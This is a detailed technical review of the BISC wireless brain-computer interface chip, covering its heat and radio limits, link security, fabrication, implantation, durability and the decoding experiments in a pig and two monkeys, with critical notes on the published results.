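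The published temperature tests took place in air. Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that the chip ran at 37 °C in ambient air, and noted that air is a far worse coolant than the inside of a head. They measured the chip's power use at 38.8 mW. The later value of 63.5 mW, which the article rounds up to 64, includes losses in the chip's own coil, which may partly explain the difference. Jung and colleagues repeated the test with a thermal camera and a fully coated chip in still air at 25 °C. Measurements in air can't establish how many degrees the chip would add to brain tissue, which is already at about 37 °C, and safety depends on that increase. The recording software displays a temperature reading from the implant, so the team can monitor it in a living animal.

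Heat limits the number of channels more tightly than the radio rules do. The transmitter uses 39 picojoules per pulse. When half the bits are 1s, the pulses use about 2 mW of the whole transceiver's 12.2 mW, and the receiver and timing circuits presumably use most of the rest. Doubling the data rate would add only another 2 mW for the pulses, but the converters and the controller would also have to run faster. Sending every electrode's signal at 8,475 samples a second would take about 135 mW for the pulses alone, nearly twice the chip's heat limit.

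The power link has its own exposure limit, which regulators express as a specific absorption rate, the radio power that each kilogram of tissue absorbs. The team chose 13.56 MHz partly to keep this rate below 2 watts per kilogram. The evidence for this is a simulation of a six-layer head with the implant 1.5 cm deep. At 2 cm, the headstage would have to drive its coil harder. Jung and colleagues attribute the 2 W/kg limit to the FCC, but the journal article cites a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The FCC's limit for the general public is stricter, at 1.6 W/kg averaged over any gram of tissue. A device for patients in the United States would have to meet the limit that applies there.

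### The relay station and its software

The headstage is a stack of four circuit boards made from commercial parts. The data antenna is at the bottom, nearest the skin, with the power coil just above it. The coil has a 2.5 cm gap in the middle so it does not block the antenna. The other two boards hold the radio circuits and the amplifier that drives the coil.

The HDMI cable to the processor module can be up to 5 m long. Instead of video, it carries 12 V power, the radio data, a clock signal and commands. The module's programmable logic handles the incoming stream and sends precisely timed commands. The module can save recordings on a memory card or send them over Ethernet or Wi-Fi. Continuous recording produces about 39 gigabytes an hour. For the vision experiments, the team sent the data over Ethernet to a Windows computer.

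A researcher controls the system from a program that shows the recorded waveforms, 16 channels to a page. Sliders set the gain and filter, and a map of the array shows which pixels are recording. The program sends requests to the relay station through a RESTful interface, a type that many websites use. Python software on the relay station passes them to the programmable logic, which translates them into the chip's own instructions.

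The chip accepts only seven instructions. Four start or stop an operation: power on the amplifiers, record, stimulate and halt. Two change settings, one for the chip in general and one for the pixels that will stimulate. The seventh reads back the current settings. With so few instructions, the controller on the chip can stay small, while the complicated software runs outside the head, where the team can update it without surgery.

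The relay station works with one implant at a time. The article suggests laying several chips side by side to cover more of the cortex, with a required spacing of at least 5 mm. The user would select a chip by moving the headstage over it, so more chips would give a choice of places to record from but no additional simultaneous channels. Recording from several chips at once would require a new relay station and probably a new radio protocol, because Jung and colleagues designed the present protocol for a single user, and two chips sending pulses in the same band would interfere.

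A relay worn elsewhere on the head would be more comfortable than a block directly over the implant. Bilir, Ladic and colleagues (2026) propose a pair of antennas, one embedded in the skull and the other on the upper rim of the ear, and evaluate the link within the limit on radio exposure. This would help with BISC's data but not its power, because the coil has to stay within a couple of centimetres of the chip. It would be easier to place a separate coil over the implant and put the electronics elsewhere. The BISC team proposes a similar design, in which two cables connect a single circuit board to a wearable antenna.

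### Security of the link

Jung and colleagues describe the radio protocol down to the fields of each packet. A command packet contains synchronisation bits, a three-bit instruction code, the instruction's parameters and error-correction bits. The error correction protects only against accidental errors, because anyone who knows the format can compute valid check bits for a false command. The description mentions neither encryption, which would make the data unreadable to an outsider, nor authentication, which would let the chip check that a command comes from its own relay station. These omissions are understandable in a laboratory prototype for animals, but they would be a serious weakness in a device for patients.

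An eavesdropper could obtain the raw recordings. What the recordings would reveal depends on where the chip lies and how well the eavesdropper could decode them, which usually takes training data from the same brain. False commands are more worrying. An attacker could halt a recording, or change the gain or filter so that a decoder receives distorted signals. Either could cause an accident if the user is steering a wheelchair or robotic arm with the implant. The attacker could also order the chip to stimulate the brain. The circuit limits each pulse to about 1 mA and each phase to 350 µs, but the published instruction set does not appear to limit how often the pulses repeat. Badly placed or rapidly repeated stimulation of the cortex can set off a seizure.

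The link's short range offers some protection. It works over a few centimetres, tissue absorbs nearly all of the signal, and the chip responds only while a coil is powering it. A sensitive antenna could probably pick up the pulses from further away than the headstage does, and a stronger transmitter could also reach the chip from further away, but not from across a city.

The relay station is the easier target because it is a Linux computer that can join a network. Whoever controls it can read every recording and issue every command without attacking the radio link. It also sets the power in the coil, so an intruder might be able to overheat the implant. The control program includes SSH, a standard encrypted way to log in to another computer, which protects the login session but not the radio link between the headstage and the chip.

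Authenticating commands would add fairly little overhead, because commands are short and infrequent and the incoming link has spare capacity. Protecting the recordings would be harder. Encryption doesn't have to lengthen the data, but the chip would have to encrypt 87 Mbps using only the roughly 8 mW left before it reaches its heat limit. Detecting altered data would require extra bits in each packet, and the outgoing link is already full, so the designers would have to drop some channels or sample more slowly.

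## Thinning, sealing and implanting the chip

BISC's circuits are made on a silicon disc about three-quarters of a millimetre thick. A chip cut straight from that disc would be rigid, and salty body fluid would corrode any exposed metal. The BISC team therefore adds new electrodes, removes about 97% of the silicon and coats the thinned chip in plastic.

### From factory wafer to implant

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips in a 0.13 µm process, named for the size of its smallest features. Those features are coarse by the standards of modern processors, but the process can combine on one chip the analogue, higher-voltage and ordinary logic circuits that BISC needs.

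The chips arrive with a layer of silicon oxide and nitride over their top metal layer, which is aluminium. At each electrode site, the team etches through this layer and dissolves the aluminium, exposing a barrier layer of tantalum. It then deposits 240 nanometres (nm) of titanium nitride on the tantalum. Removing the aluminium keeps a metal that corrodes in salty fluid out from under the electrodes.

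The front coat is 2.5 µm of polyimide, a tough plastic common in flexible electronics. The team spreads it on as a liquid, bakes it at 350 °C for half an hour and uses an oxygen plasma to open a hole over each electrode. The first layer of titanium nitride protects the metal during processing. The team adds a second layer, 360 nm thick, in the holes to form the rough surface of the finished electrodes.

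For small batches, the team works on a piece of wafer with 16 chips. It saws them apart, glues them face down on glass, then grinds and polishes the backs until about 25 µm of silicon remains. A vapour of parylene, another polymer, then condenses on the backs as a 10 µm coat. Acetone dissolves the glue and frees the chips.

Grinding leaves defects in the silicon beneath the ground surface. Cracks can start at these defects when the chip bends, so the surface needs extensive polishing. For whole wafers, Jung and colleagues developed a gentler method that dissolves the silicon in a mixture of hydrofluoric, nitric and acetic acids. The mixture removes 4.28 µm a minute, evenly across the wafer. Thinning a wafer from the standard thickness of about 775 µm with acid alone would take roughly three hours.

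The order of the later steps also changes. A laser cuts the chips apart after thinning, while they are still stuck to a carrier wafer. The parylene then coats the backs and fills the 100 µm gaps between the chips. A second laser cuts a narrower line down the middle of each gap, leaving a 20 µm rim of parylene around every chip.

The team reports up to 200 implants per 200 mm wafer, although a figure caption in the same document gives the number as more than 100. Neither number is a count of working chips. The wafer has the area of 218 chips, but some at the rim would be incomplete, so 200 is close to the most that could fit.

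The chip could be thinned further, to about 10 µm of silicon, a limit set by the depth of a buried layer that isolates the pixels from the rest of the circuitry. Acid etching has reached 15 µm, which would make the silicon nearly five times easier to bend than at 25 µm. With grinding, the team found that it could safely thin the chip to 25 µm and keep it working.

### How far the chip can bend

A sheet's stiffness rises with the cube of its thickness, so thinning the silicon from 775 to 25 µm makes it about 30,000 times easier to bend. BISC can follow gentle curves, but it doesn't sink into every crease as wet tissue paper would. Shepard's description of the chip as resting on the brain "like a piece of wet tissue paper", quoted by Columbia Engineering, therefore overstates its flexibility.

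Jung and colleagues calculated how gentle a curve must be for the chip to wrap around it. A wet sheet wraps around a cylinder if the water sticking to it releases more energy than is needed to bend it. The smallest radius at which this happens is √(B/2γ), where B is the sheet's bending stiffness and γ is the surface tension of water. With B at 130 micronewton-metres and γ at 72 millinewtons per metre, the radius is 30 mm. The brain's surface has about the same radius in the regions they studied, if its grooves are ignored.

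This calculation probably underestimates the stiffness. The team added up the stiffnesses of the separate layers, which is correct for layers that can slide over one another, but BISC's layers are bonded together and so resist bending more. In a more convincing physical test, a thinned chip wrapped itself around a wet glass beaker of 30 mm radius, while a chip of the original thickness stayed flat.

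Even that test is only a partial model of the brain. Unlike a beaker, the brain curves in two directions, so a flat sheet can't cover it without stretching or wrinkling. Surface tension also acts only where water meets air, so once the surgeon has closed the dura and fluid surrounds the chip, pressure from the dura presumably has to hold it in place.

Still, some flexibility helps. A rigid, flat chip 12 mm wide, touching the brain at its centre, would stand about 0.6 mm off the surface at the middle of each edge, and pushing it down could injure the tissue. The grooves of the cortex curve more tightly, with radii down to about 1 mm. According to the same calculation, a plain sheet of parylene 5 µm thick could follow them, but BISC would lie across the top.

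### What a 1 mm bend would require

*A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface with 65,536 electrodes and 1,024 channels* gives a calculated minimum bending radius of about 1 mm for the chip, provided that thinning leaves few defects in the silicon. Flawless silicon can stretch by about 1% before it breaks. In a bent sheet, one layer (the neutral plane) neither stretches nor shortens, and the strain elsewhere is d/r, where d is the distance from that plane and r is the radius of the bend. In a plain slab 25 µm thick, the outer surface is 12.5 µm from the neutral plane, so it would reach 1% strain at a radius of 1.25 mm.

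The finished chip's wiring and coatings shift the neutral plane to 5 µm below the front of the silicon, so the chip can bend more tightly in one direction than in the other. The minimum bend radius is 0.5 mm when the front is on the outside of the bend. Jung and colleagues calculate 1.5 mm when the back is on the outside, though 20 µm of silicon beyond the neutral plane would give 2 mm.

In theory, nearly perfect silicon can bend to a radius of 1 mm before it breaks, but real chips have defects and break at much gentler bends. When the team bent chips to a radius of 10 mm, the silicon survived with its front on the outside but fractured with its back on the outside, at a strain of no more than about 0.2%.

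The brain bends the chip in its weaker direction, because the electrodes face inwards and the back is on the outside of the curve. At a radius of 30 mm, the back of the silicon stretches by about 0.07%, a third of the strain that broke the test chip. That margin should be enough for a chip lying still. Jung and colleagues report no fractures in living animals and think only handling during surgery is likely to cause one. The pig's chip fractured when they removed the brain after death, but it stayed in one piece.

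### The implant's volume

The chip's volume is 7.2 mm³, the figure given in both the article and the thesis *A Wireless, Minimally Invasive, Subdural-Contained Brain-Computer Interface with High Spatiotemporal Resolution*. The press release's figure of 3 mm³ is too small, because a 12 × 12 mm chip of that volume would be only 21 µm thick, thinner than its silicon alone.

The smaller figure, 3 mm³, has spread through the trade press. Electronic Specifier's *A hair-thin silicon chip changing brain-computer interface design* repeats it, along with a claim that BISC occupies less than a thousandth of the volume of a conventional device. That claim holds for the larger implants in Jung and colleagues' comparison, even if BISC's volume is 7.2 mm³. The smallest implant in the comparison, Neuralink's, is about 3,300 mm³ without its electrodes, which is more than 1,000 times BISC's volume at 3 mm³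 but only about 460 times at 7.2 mm³.

### The operation

To implant BISC, the surgeon performs a craniotomy, removing a piece of skull about 25 × 23 mm, then lifts the dura away from the brain and makes a straight cut in it. The cut is to one side of the implant site so that no stitches lie over the chip. The surgeon inserts the chip electrode side down on top of a commercial strip electrode, a thin, flexible strip that serves as a tray, then stitches the dura, replaces the bone and closes the skin.

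In the pig, the team also used the strip to choose where to place the chip. They connected it to standard recording equipment, stimulated the animal's nerves to find where the cortex responded most strongly, and then slid the chip to that spot through a 15 mm cut in the dura. The 24 kg pig received two chips, one over each half of the brain.

The operation on the monkey in the vision experiments differed in some details. Before cutting the dura, the team made the animal breathe faster. This lowers carbon dioxide in the blood, which narrows the brain's blood vessels and shrinks the brain slightly, leaving more room to work. According to the supplementary methods, the team inserted the chip with a guide made for deep brain stimulation instead of a strip electrode. The methods also list the cut as 1.8 mm long, presumably a mistake for 1.8 cm, since a chip 12 mm wide would not fit through the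 shorter cut.

The team placed the chip differently in the monkey that reached for a target. This monkey already had a permanent 4 × 2 cm opening in its skull and dura, covered by a removable glass window. The team glued the chip to the glass and screwed the window into place. That experiment is useful evidence about the electronics, but not about sliding a chip under the dura or leaving it there.

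Implanting the chip is simpler than implanting a canister, but it carries the usual risks of open brain surgery, such as bleeding, infection and leaking cerebrospinal fluid.

### Replacing a chip

Several months after the first operation on the monkey in the vision experiments, the team reopened the skull and cut the dura along the old scar. They pulled out the chip with graphite forceps and slid in a new one. According to the article, this took less than ten minutes. That probably covers only the exchange, because anaesthesia, opening the scalp and closing the wound would take much longer.

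All the published recordings from this monkey's visual cortex come from the replacement chip. It is encouraging that the cortex still gave usable signals after months under one implant and a second operation. Jung and colleagues do not say why they replaced the first chip, or how well it was working by then. If it had failed, the reason would be some of the most useful evidence of how long the implant can last.

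Patients might outlive several generations of electronics, so being able to exchange the implant easily would matter a great deal to them. But this was only one exchange in one animal. Scar tissue can make a second brain operation harder than the first, and more of it may form over years than over a few months.

The team expects to move to a less invasive operation, in which the surgeon would slide the chip through a small slit in the skull and dura. The published operations all used a craniotomy, though news coverage of the chip sliding into place can give the impression that the slit operation has already been done. The slit would have to be at least 12 mm long unless the surgeon curled the chip, which would be risky because the chip can bend only so far. The surgeon would also see less of the brain's surface. In the pig, an open view helped the team find the right spot and avoid large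 veins, so a slit operation would probably need brain scans and some way to follow the chip as it moves.

### The pig's brain after five weeks

Five weeks after surgery, the team removed the pig's brain and examined thin slices under a microscope. It compared tissue from beneath the electrodes with tissue from the edge of the implant and from the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, well away from the operation. It used three stains:

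- Haematoxylin and eosin, the standard stain in pathology, shows the general structure of the tissue. Beneath the electrodes, it revealed no noticeable damage.
- NeuN marks neurons. It also showed nothing abnormal beneath the electrodes.
- Iba1 marks microglia, the brain's resident immune cells. It revealed a mild microgliosis, meaning that these cells had reacted, from the surface of the cortex down to the white matter.

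The cortex had a small lesion near the front edge of the chip, where it had lost tissue and neurons. Jung and colleagues attribute the lesion to the strip electrode that carried the chip in. The location is consistent with this, since the chip entered from the front. A softer or thinner tool might prevent such injuries, but for now the tool is part of the procedure, so any damage it causes is a risk of getting the implant.

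The cause of the microgliosis is harder to establish. The occipital tissue had neither a chip nor an operation above it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the implant from that of the surgery. The other half of the brain could not serve as a control because it had its own chip. To separate the two effects, the team would need an animal that had the same operation but no implant. The team also did not stain for astrocytes, the cells that form much of the scar around penetrating electrodes.

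The result supports only the claim that a chip can lie on the cortex for five weeks without obvious harm to the tissue directly beneath it. The experiment did not test continuous use, though a patient might use the implant for many hours a day. The chip produces heat only while the headstage powers it, and the published account describes a single recording session between the pig's surgery and its death.

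### How a sealed chip fails

Older implants sit in metal or ceramic cases that keep water out for decades. BISC has polymer coatings instead, and water molecules pass through a few micrometres of parylene or polyimide within days at most. The coatings therefore have to protect the chip by sticking firmly to it everywhere, so that the water in them stays dispersed and does little harm. Where a coating has come loose or never stuck properly, liquid can collect in the gap, dissolve salts and start to corrode the metal. The corrosion can lift more of the coating, which makes room for more liquid.

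Good adhesion can last for years. *Silicone encapsulation of thin-film SiOx, SiOxNy and SiC* describes earlier tests in which a researcher named Edell coated fine platinum tracks with silicone and kept them at 37 °C with a constant 5 V across them. Some samples were still insulated after seven years. However, platinum hardly corrodes, and real chips contain more vulnerable materials. The same article notes that the silicon nitride and oxynitride that seal many chips dissolve in condensed water, and that chloride, abundant in body fluid, attacks aluminium.

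More direct evidence comes from Nanbakhsh, Idil and colleagues (2025), in *On the longevity and inherent hermeticity of silicon-ICs*. They took chips from two factories, covered part of each chip with silicone and left the rest bare. They then aged the chips for up to a year, some in an accelerated laboratory test and some implanted in animals. In the laboratory test, the circuits kept working even where the fluid touched them directly. But the bare areas began to degrade, while the coated areas changed little.

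These findings are encouraging for BISC because they suggest that a chip's own oxide and nitride layers block water fairly well and that a soft polymer can slow the damage further. They don't apply directly, because BISC is coated with polyimide and parylene instead of silicone. Its front coating also has 65,536 holes, one for each electrode. Each hole is about 14 µm across, so their edges add up to roughly 3.7 metres, and fluid could creep under the polyimide anywhere along them. The power coil and part of the data antenna are close to the surface, in the chip's top metal layers. The electrodes rest at 0 V relative to the body of the chip, which helps because a steady voltage would speed up corrosion.

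Different kinds of failure should look different in the recordings. Fluid under the coating would probably first make a few neighbouring channels saturate, fall silent or show the same signal. If it reached one of the control lines that run across the array, a whole row or column of pixels could fail together. If the coil were damaged, the headstage would have to transmit more power to keep the chip at 2 V, so a log of its output over several months could give early warning. Damage to a voltage regulator or the radio could stop the whole implant at once, because all the channels share them.

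The implant can also lose its signal while the electronics work perfectly. The body tends to wrap foreign objects in fibrous tissue, which can grow under an array and lift it off the brain. Responses would then become weaker and more alike on neighbouring electrodes, while the amplifier noise stayed the same. This would be especially harmful for BISC because its electrodes are less than 30 µm apart, and even a thin layer of tissue would be thicker than that. Doctors often check for this by measuring the impedance of each electrode, but none of the chip's seven instructions measures impedance.

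### What two months can show about lifetime

The longest published recordings come from the monkey's replacement chip and run to 64 days after surgery. The signals were steady over the last four weeks. At least one chip therefore had no serious coating flaws, such as pinholes or poor adhesion, which would have shown up within two months. Slow corrosion could take longer to appear.

The sample is also tiny. If one chip survives for 64 days, we can be 95% confident only that the average lifetime is more than 21 days (64 divided by 3), even if we generously assume that chips fail at random and at a constant rate, with no wear. The true average may be far longer, but showing an average of ten years with the same confidence would take about 30 chip-years without a failure. Even that would not be enough if the chips wear out, because testing 180 chips for two months each would add up to 30 chip-years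 but could miss wear that appears later.

Engineers can test an implant's durability without waiting years by ageing it in hot salt water. As a rule of thumb, chemical reactions double in speed for every 10 °C rise, so a year at 67 °C simulates about eight years at body temperature. The rule fails if heat causes damage that would not occur in the body, or if the cause of failure is mechanical or biological. Still, testing a few dozen BISC chips this way, while they are powered and recording, could reveal far more about the coatings than the animal experiments have. Jung and colleagues report no such test.

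## Decoding touch in a pig and arm movement in a monkey

The BISC team's first two animal experiments tested whether the chip's recordings contain usable information about touch and movement. In a pig, a statistical model identified which of five places on the body had received an electric pulse. In a monkey, another model estimated how fast the arm was moving. Both experiments recorded from electrodes more than 400 µm apart, so neither tested the chip's fine spacing.

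### Electric pulses to a pig's snout and forelimb

Jung and colleagues chose a pig because its large, folded brain is more like a human's than a small laboratory animal's is. Two weeks after implanting the chip, they anaesthetised the pig again and put fine needle electrodes under its skin at five sites: one at the median nerve in a forelimb and four on the snout, which sends signals to a large area of a pig's somatosensory cortex. At each site, they raised the current in steps of 0.5 mA until the animal twitched. They recorded the responses to about 200 pulses per site, each 0.3 ms long, at 2.79 pulses per second.

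A pulse like this produces a somatosensory evoked potential, a brief wave of voltage in the cortex that follows the stimulus after a fixed delay. When the team averaged the responses to 100 pulses, the timing of the peaks was similar to that in earlier studies of pigs. The pattern of responses across the array also matched the known map of the body in the pig's cortex, which electrical interference from the stimulator would be unlikely to reproduce.

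### Identifying the site from a single response

A brain-computer interface usually can't wait for 100 repetitions, so the team also trained a classifier to identify the site from the response to a single pulse. It used 100 responses from each site and only the 158 channels that never saturated. The team removed activity above 300 Hz and subtracted each channel's average voltage just before the pulse. They ignored everything later than 50 ms after the pulse because the stimulator sent a timing signal to the relay station at 55 ms, which interfered with the recording.

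Each response still consisted of more than 10,000 numbers, many of them nearly redundant because neighbouring channels and successive samples gave similar values. The team used principal component analysis to find the combinations of numbers that varied most between responses, kept enough of them to account for 80% of the variance, and gave these to a linear discriminant model. The model represents the responses from each site as a cloud of points around an average, gives all five clouds the same shape, and assigns a new response to the cloud it fits best.

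The team used tenfold cross-validation to test the model on responses it had not been trained on. They divided the 500 responses into ten groups, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until every group had been tested. The model identified 489 of the 500 responses correctly, an accuracy of 97.8% with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 97% to 99% across the five sites.

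The score is high partly because the test was easy. An electric pulse, unlike natural touch, makes many nerve fibres fire at the same instant, and the team made the pulses strong enough to cause twitching. The animal lay still under anaesthesia, so little other movement or sensation interfered with the signal. The model also received the exact time of every pulse and only had to choose among five sites. It did not have to detect whether a touch had occurred, or estimate how hard it was or where it fell between two sites.

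Mahoney, Grayden and John (2025) recorded responses of this kind in sheep with electrodes under the scalp, so recording them doesn't require an implant on the brain, either.

The order of the pulses may have made the test even easier. The pulses ran in a continuous train, so each site's responses probably came from a single block lasting a little over a minute. If the depth of anaesthesia changed between blocks, the responses would have changed too, and the model could have used that difference to tell the sites apart. Stimulating the sites in random order would rule this out. A quicker check would be to train the same model on the 50 ms before each pulse, where it should do no better than 20%.

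Despite these reservations, the pig experiment is good evidence that the whole system works. The skull was closed, the chip had been in place for two weeks, and power and data passed through the skin. Individual responses were clear enough to classify even though more than a third of the channels were unusable. But the experiment provides little evidence about how well BISC could decode the sensations of an awake, moving animal.

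### A monkey reaching for a stick

The monkey's task was closer to what a patient would need, because the animal was awake and moved when it chose. The implant was less realistic, because the chip sat on the glass window in the monkey's skull and the team made only short recordings. The chip lay across the central sulcus, mostly over M1 but with a substantial part over S1.

The monkey, an 11-year-old male rhesus macaque, sat in a chair with its head held still while an experimenter held out a wooden stick at the limit of the monkey's reach. The monkey reached with its right arm, grabbed the stick and pulled its arm back for a food reward. It had no cue to start, and it ignored the task most of the time. The team got 44 clean reaches from about six minutes of recording.

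Three cameras filmed the arm, and DeepLabCut, a program that uses a neural network to track body parts in video, located the wrist 60 times a second. A metal plate on the chair hid the wrist when the monkey pulled its arm back under it. The team interpolated across these gaps, even those longer than two seconds, and smoothed both the positions and the velocities over 200 ms, so the velocity that the decoder had to match was partly an estimate.

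### From voltage to velocity

The monkey's recordings needed more cleaning than the pig's. Even the 180 channels that did not saturate picked up the monkey's 3 Hz heartbeat. Jung and colleagues did not see such a strong heartbeat signal in their other animal experiments. The glass window may explain the difference, since the brain pulses slightly with every heartbeat and a chip fixed to the skull can't move with it.

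The team used singular value decomposition, which separates a recording into patterns that many channels share, and subtracted the five patterns with the strongest 3 Hz rhythm. They didn't filter out the affected frequencies because that would also have removed slow brain signals related to movement.

They then extracted four measures of activity from each channel:

- The local motor potential (LMP) is the slow rise and fall of the voltage, averaged over 50 ms.
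- Beta power is the strength of activity between 10 and 30 Hz.
- Low gamma power covers 30 to 70 Hz.
- High gamma power covers 70 to 190 Hz.

To estimate the velocity at a given moment, the decoder used these measures at 19 time points, 52 ms apart, from 0.47 s before that moment to 0.47 s after it. With 180 channels, four measures and 19 time points, it had 13,680 inputs.

It had far fewer examples to learn from. Six minutes of recording, at one estimate every 100 ms, gives about 3,600 examples, and many of those came from periods when the monkey wasn't reaching. With more inputs than examples, ordinary linear regression can fit the training data perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of which would fail on new data. The team used partial least squares regression, which first combines the inputs into a small number of components, much as principal component analysis does. But each component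 is built from inputs that vary together with the velocity, not just those that vary most.

The team tested this decoder with fivefold cross-validation. They appear to have used the same five parts of the data to choose the number of components and to measure the final performance, which would make the decoder look slightly better than it is.

How they divided the data could matter more. Estimates 100 ms apart share most of their inputs, so shuffling individual moments among the five parts would have made the test data closely resemble the training data. Jung and colleagues don't say whether they shuffled, but the software they used, scikit-learn, keeps neighbouring moments together by default.

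### How good is a correlation of 0.53?

The decoder's estimates of front-to-back wrist velocity had a correlation of 0.53 (standard error 0.04) with the measured values, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. The estimates account for about 28% of the variance in velocity (the square of the correlation).

Even with the best possible scaling, the decoder's typical error would be √(1 − 0.28), or about 85%, of the error from always guessing the average velocity. The decoder clearly picked up something related to the movement, but a robotic arm that followed its estimates directly would often move at the wrong speed or in the wrong direction.

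The correlation for up-and-down velocity was 0.50, but this adds little to the forward result because the monkey's hand moved up as it moved forward, and the two velocities were themselves correlated at 0.96. The decoder could not reliably estimate left-to-right velocity, probably because the experimenter always held the stick near the middle of the monkey's body. The correlation for speed, regardless of direction, was also 0.50.

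The experiment therefore tested only one kind of movement, out to the stick and back. A decoder could do fairly well by detecting each reach and producing roughly the average movement. Showing that BISC can distinguish between movements would require the monkey to reach for targets in several directions. Individual finger movements, which patients would need for typing or handling objects, would be even harder to decode. *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface with 65,536 electrodes and 1,024 channels* leaves open whether the fine detail that the team decoded from the visual cortex is also available in areas that control movement or speech.

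### Which signals contributed most

The LMP and high gamma power contributed most to the decoder, judging by the size of their weights. Both fluctuated in time with the monkey's movements. High gamma power plausibly carries information about movement because it tends to rise when nearby neurons fire.

The LMP's contribution is more surprising, because the team had set the chip's high-pass filter to 13 Hz, well above most of the LMP's frequencies. If it behaves like a simple high-pass filter, it would pass a 1 Hz signal at only about 8% of its original amplitude. The chip's lowest setting, about 4 Hz, would pass roughly 24%. That setting might improve the decoder, but it would also let through more of the heartbeat and could saturate more channels.

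Slow signals are also more vulnerable to interference from movement. If the brain pulsing against the chip could produce a strong signal, the monkey's body shifting during a reach might too, and the decoder might then be detecting motion instead of brain activity. There is some reason to doubt this, because the activity was localised and the LMP seemed to reverse sign across the central sulcus, a pattern that movement of the whole chip would not obviously create. Recording while an experimenter gently moved the monkey's chair would help settle the question.

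### Future data and feedback from the arm

The most serious limit on the result is that the decoder used recordings from after the moment it was estimating. This is legitimate for studying how brain activity relates to movement, but a device that controls a robotic arm would have to wait 0.47 s for those recordings. That delay would make the arm hard to steer, especially when the user needed to correct a mistake.

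Later recordings can also contain sensory feedback from the movement. Activity in M1 that helps to produce a movement begins before the arm moves. Once the arm moves, sensors in its muscles, joints and skin send signals back to the brain, particularly to S1, which lay under part of the chip. Touching the stick would add to these signals. Some of the decoder's performance may therefore come from the brain's response to the movement rather than from the commands that caused it. A person with a paralysed arm would produce little or none of this feedback.

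The published analysis breaks down the decoder's weights by frequency band, but not by time or brain area, so it doesn't show how much the feedback contributed. The team could find out without another experiment by limiting the decoder to the ten time points up to the present, which would leave 7,200 inputs, and to the channels over M1, which would reduce them further. If the correlation stayed near 0.5, the case for using BISC to control movement would be much stronger.

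A fully realistic version would also need filtering and heartbeat removal that can run as the signals arrive. The team ran its filters over the recording both forwards and backwards, which avoids distorting the timing but uses later data. It also removed the heartbeat signal from recordings that were already complete.

### Testing live control

Columbia Engineering presents restoring movement as one of the aims of BISC. Testing that directly would require an experiment in which the animal watches the decoder's output move something, such as a cursor on a screen. The decoder could perform better or worse there than its offline correlation suggests. An animal that sees the cursor drifting can change its brain activity to correct the drift, so even a rough decoder can sometimes be useful. But delays and sudden errors that barely affect a correlation can make a cursor impossible to control.

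A convincing test would require the monkey to hit targets in several directions with a cursor while its arm stayed still, which would remove most of the feedback from movement. The useful measures would be how often it hit the target, how long it took and how quickly the cursor responded to brain activity. Repeating the task over several weeks with a chip under a closed skull would also show how often the decoder needed retraining. The existing recordings are too short to show this.

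## Decoding what a monkey sees with neural networks

The BISC team's third animal experiment ran longer than the first two and used neural networks instead of linear models. The team closed a monkey's skull over the chip and recorded from the animal's visual cortex up to 64 days after surgery. One network estimated the tilt of a striped pattern from the brain signals. Another predicted how each channel would respond to a photograph.

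### A monkey watching a screen

The animal was a 19-year-old male rhesus macaque. Neurons in V1, V2 and V4, the areas under its chip, respond to particular places in the view, and those places move with the eyes, so the monkey had to keep looking at a small red spot on a monitor 1 m away. A titanium post held its head still while a camera tracked its eyes. The pictures began after 300 ms of steady gaze, and the monkey earned a drop of juice if it kept looking at the spot until they ended.

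Vision researchers measure sizes and positions on a screen in degrees of visual angle. At this distance, 1° covers about 1.7 cm. The monkey's gaze could wander about 0.95° from the spot before the trial failed, though Jung and colleagues found that it usually stayed much closer.

The pictures changed every 50 or 120 ms, so the team needed to know exactly when each one appeared. A light sensor on a corner of the monitor detected the changes. The team added the same pseudorandom signal to the sensor's recording and BISC's so that the two could be lined up.

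### Responses to striped patterns

The first pictures were gratings, patches of parallel stripes. Each grating was 6° across and centred 2° to the right of the red spot and 2° below it. Each trial showed 30 gratings in a row, each at a random orientation for 50 ms. BISC recorded in sparse mode.

About a third of the channels, mostly over V1, became more active between 20 and 90 Hz while the gratings were on the screen. Some of that activity was a response to the picture changing 20 times a second, regardless of orientation, and it appeared as peaks at 20 Hz and its multiples. To remove it, the team averaged each channel's response over all orientations and subtracted the average.

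The remaining signal depended on the grating's orientation. The effect appeared about 50 to 200 ms after a grating came on and was strong in the gamma band and on the channels over V1. Electrical interference from the monitor is an unlikely explanation, because it would arrive without a delay and affect channels outside V1 too.

A field potential sums the activity of many neurons, but it can still have a preferred orientation because neurons in V1 with similar preferences tend to lie close together. An electrode that picks up a small enough group of them records a stronger response to some orientations than to others.

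### From 200 ms of signal to an orientation

The team trained a convolutional neural network to estimate the orientation of each grating from the 200 ms of signal after the grating appeared. The network could use any frequencies that helped, because the team did not first filter the signal to the gamma band.

As in the pig experiment, the team first used principal component analysis, which here reduced all the usable channels to 96 combined signals that kept 93.4% of the variance. The team then divided the 200 ms into 400 steps of half a millisecond, so the network received 96 × 400 = 38,400 numbers for each grating.

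A convolutional network applies small filters repeatedly along its input. Here, the filters moved along the time axis, and each one learned to detect a brief pattern across the 96 signals. Later layers combined these patterns into longer ones. The last of the network's three layers assigned a probability to each of 36 orientation bins, which were 5° wide and covered all 180° of possible orientations.

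The network had fairly little data to learn from, since each session gave only about 300 trials without saturation, or about 9,000 gratings. Using the same filters at every time step helps because the network does not have to learn each pattern separately for every moment it might occur.

The team trained the network with a penalty that grew as the probability it gave to the correct bin fell. They tested the network on whole trials left out of training, so the overlap between the 200 ms windows of successive gratings could not make the test easier.

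### How the team calculated 45 bits per second

The team measured the decoder's performance as mutual information, which is the amount by which the recordings reduce uncertainty about the orientation:

I(θ; r) = H(θ) − H(θ | r)

Here θ is the orientation and r is the recorded response. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, calculated as −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome. H(θ) is the uncertainty about the orientation before looking at the recordings, and H(θ | r) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

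With 36 equally likely bins covering 180° of orientation, the uncertainty starts at log₂ 36 = 5.17 bits. Jung and colleagues report mutual information of about 2.27 bits, so about 2.90 bits remain. That is the uncertainty of choosing among 2^2.90, or about 7.5, equally likely bins. In effect, one response narrows the orientation to a range of about 37°.

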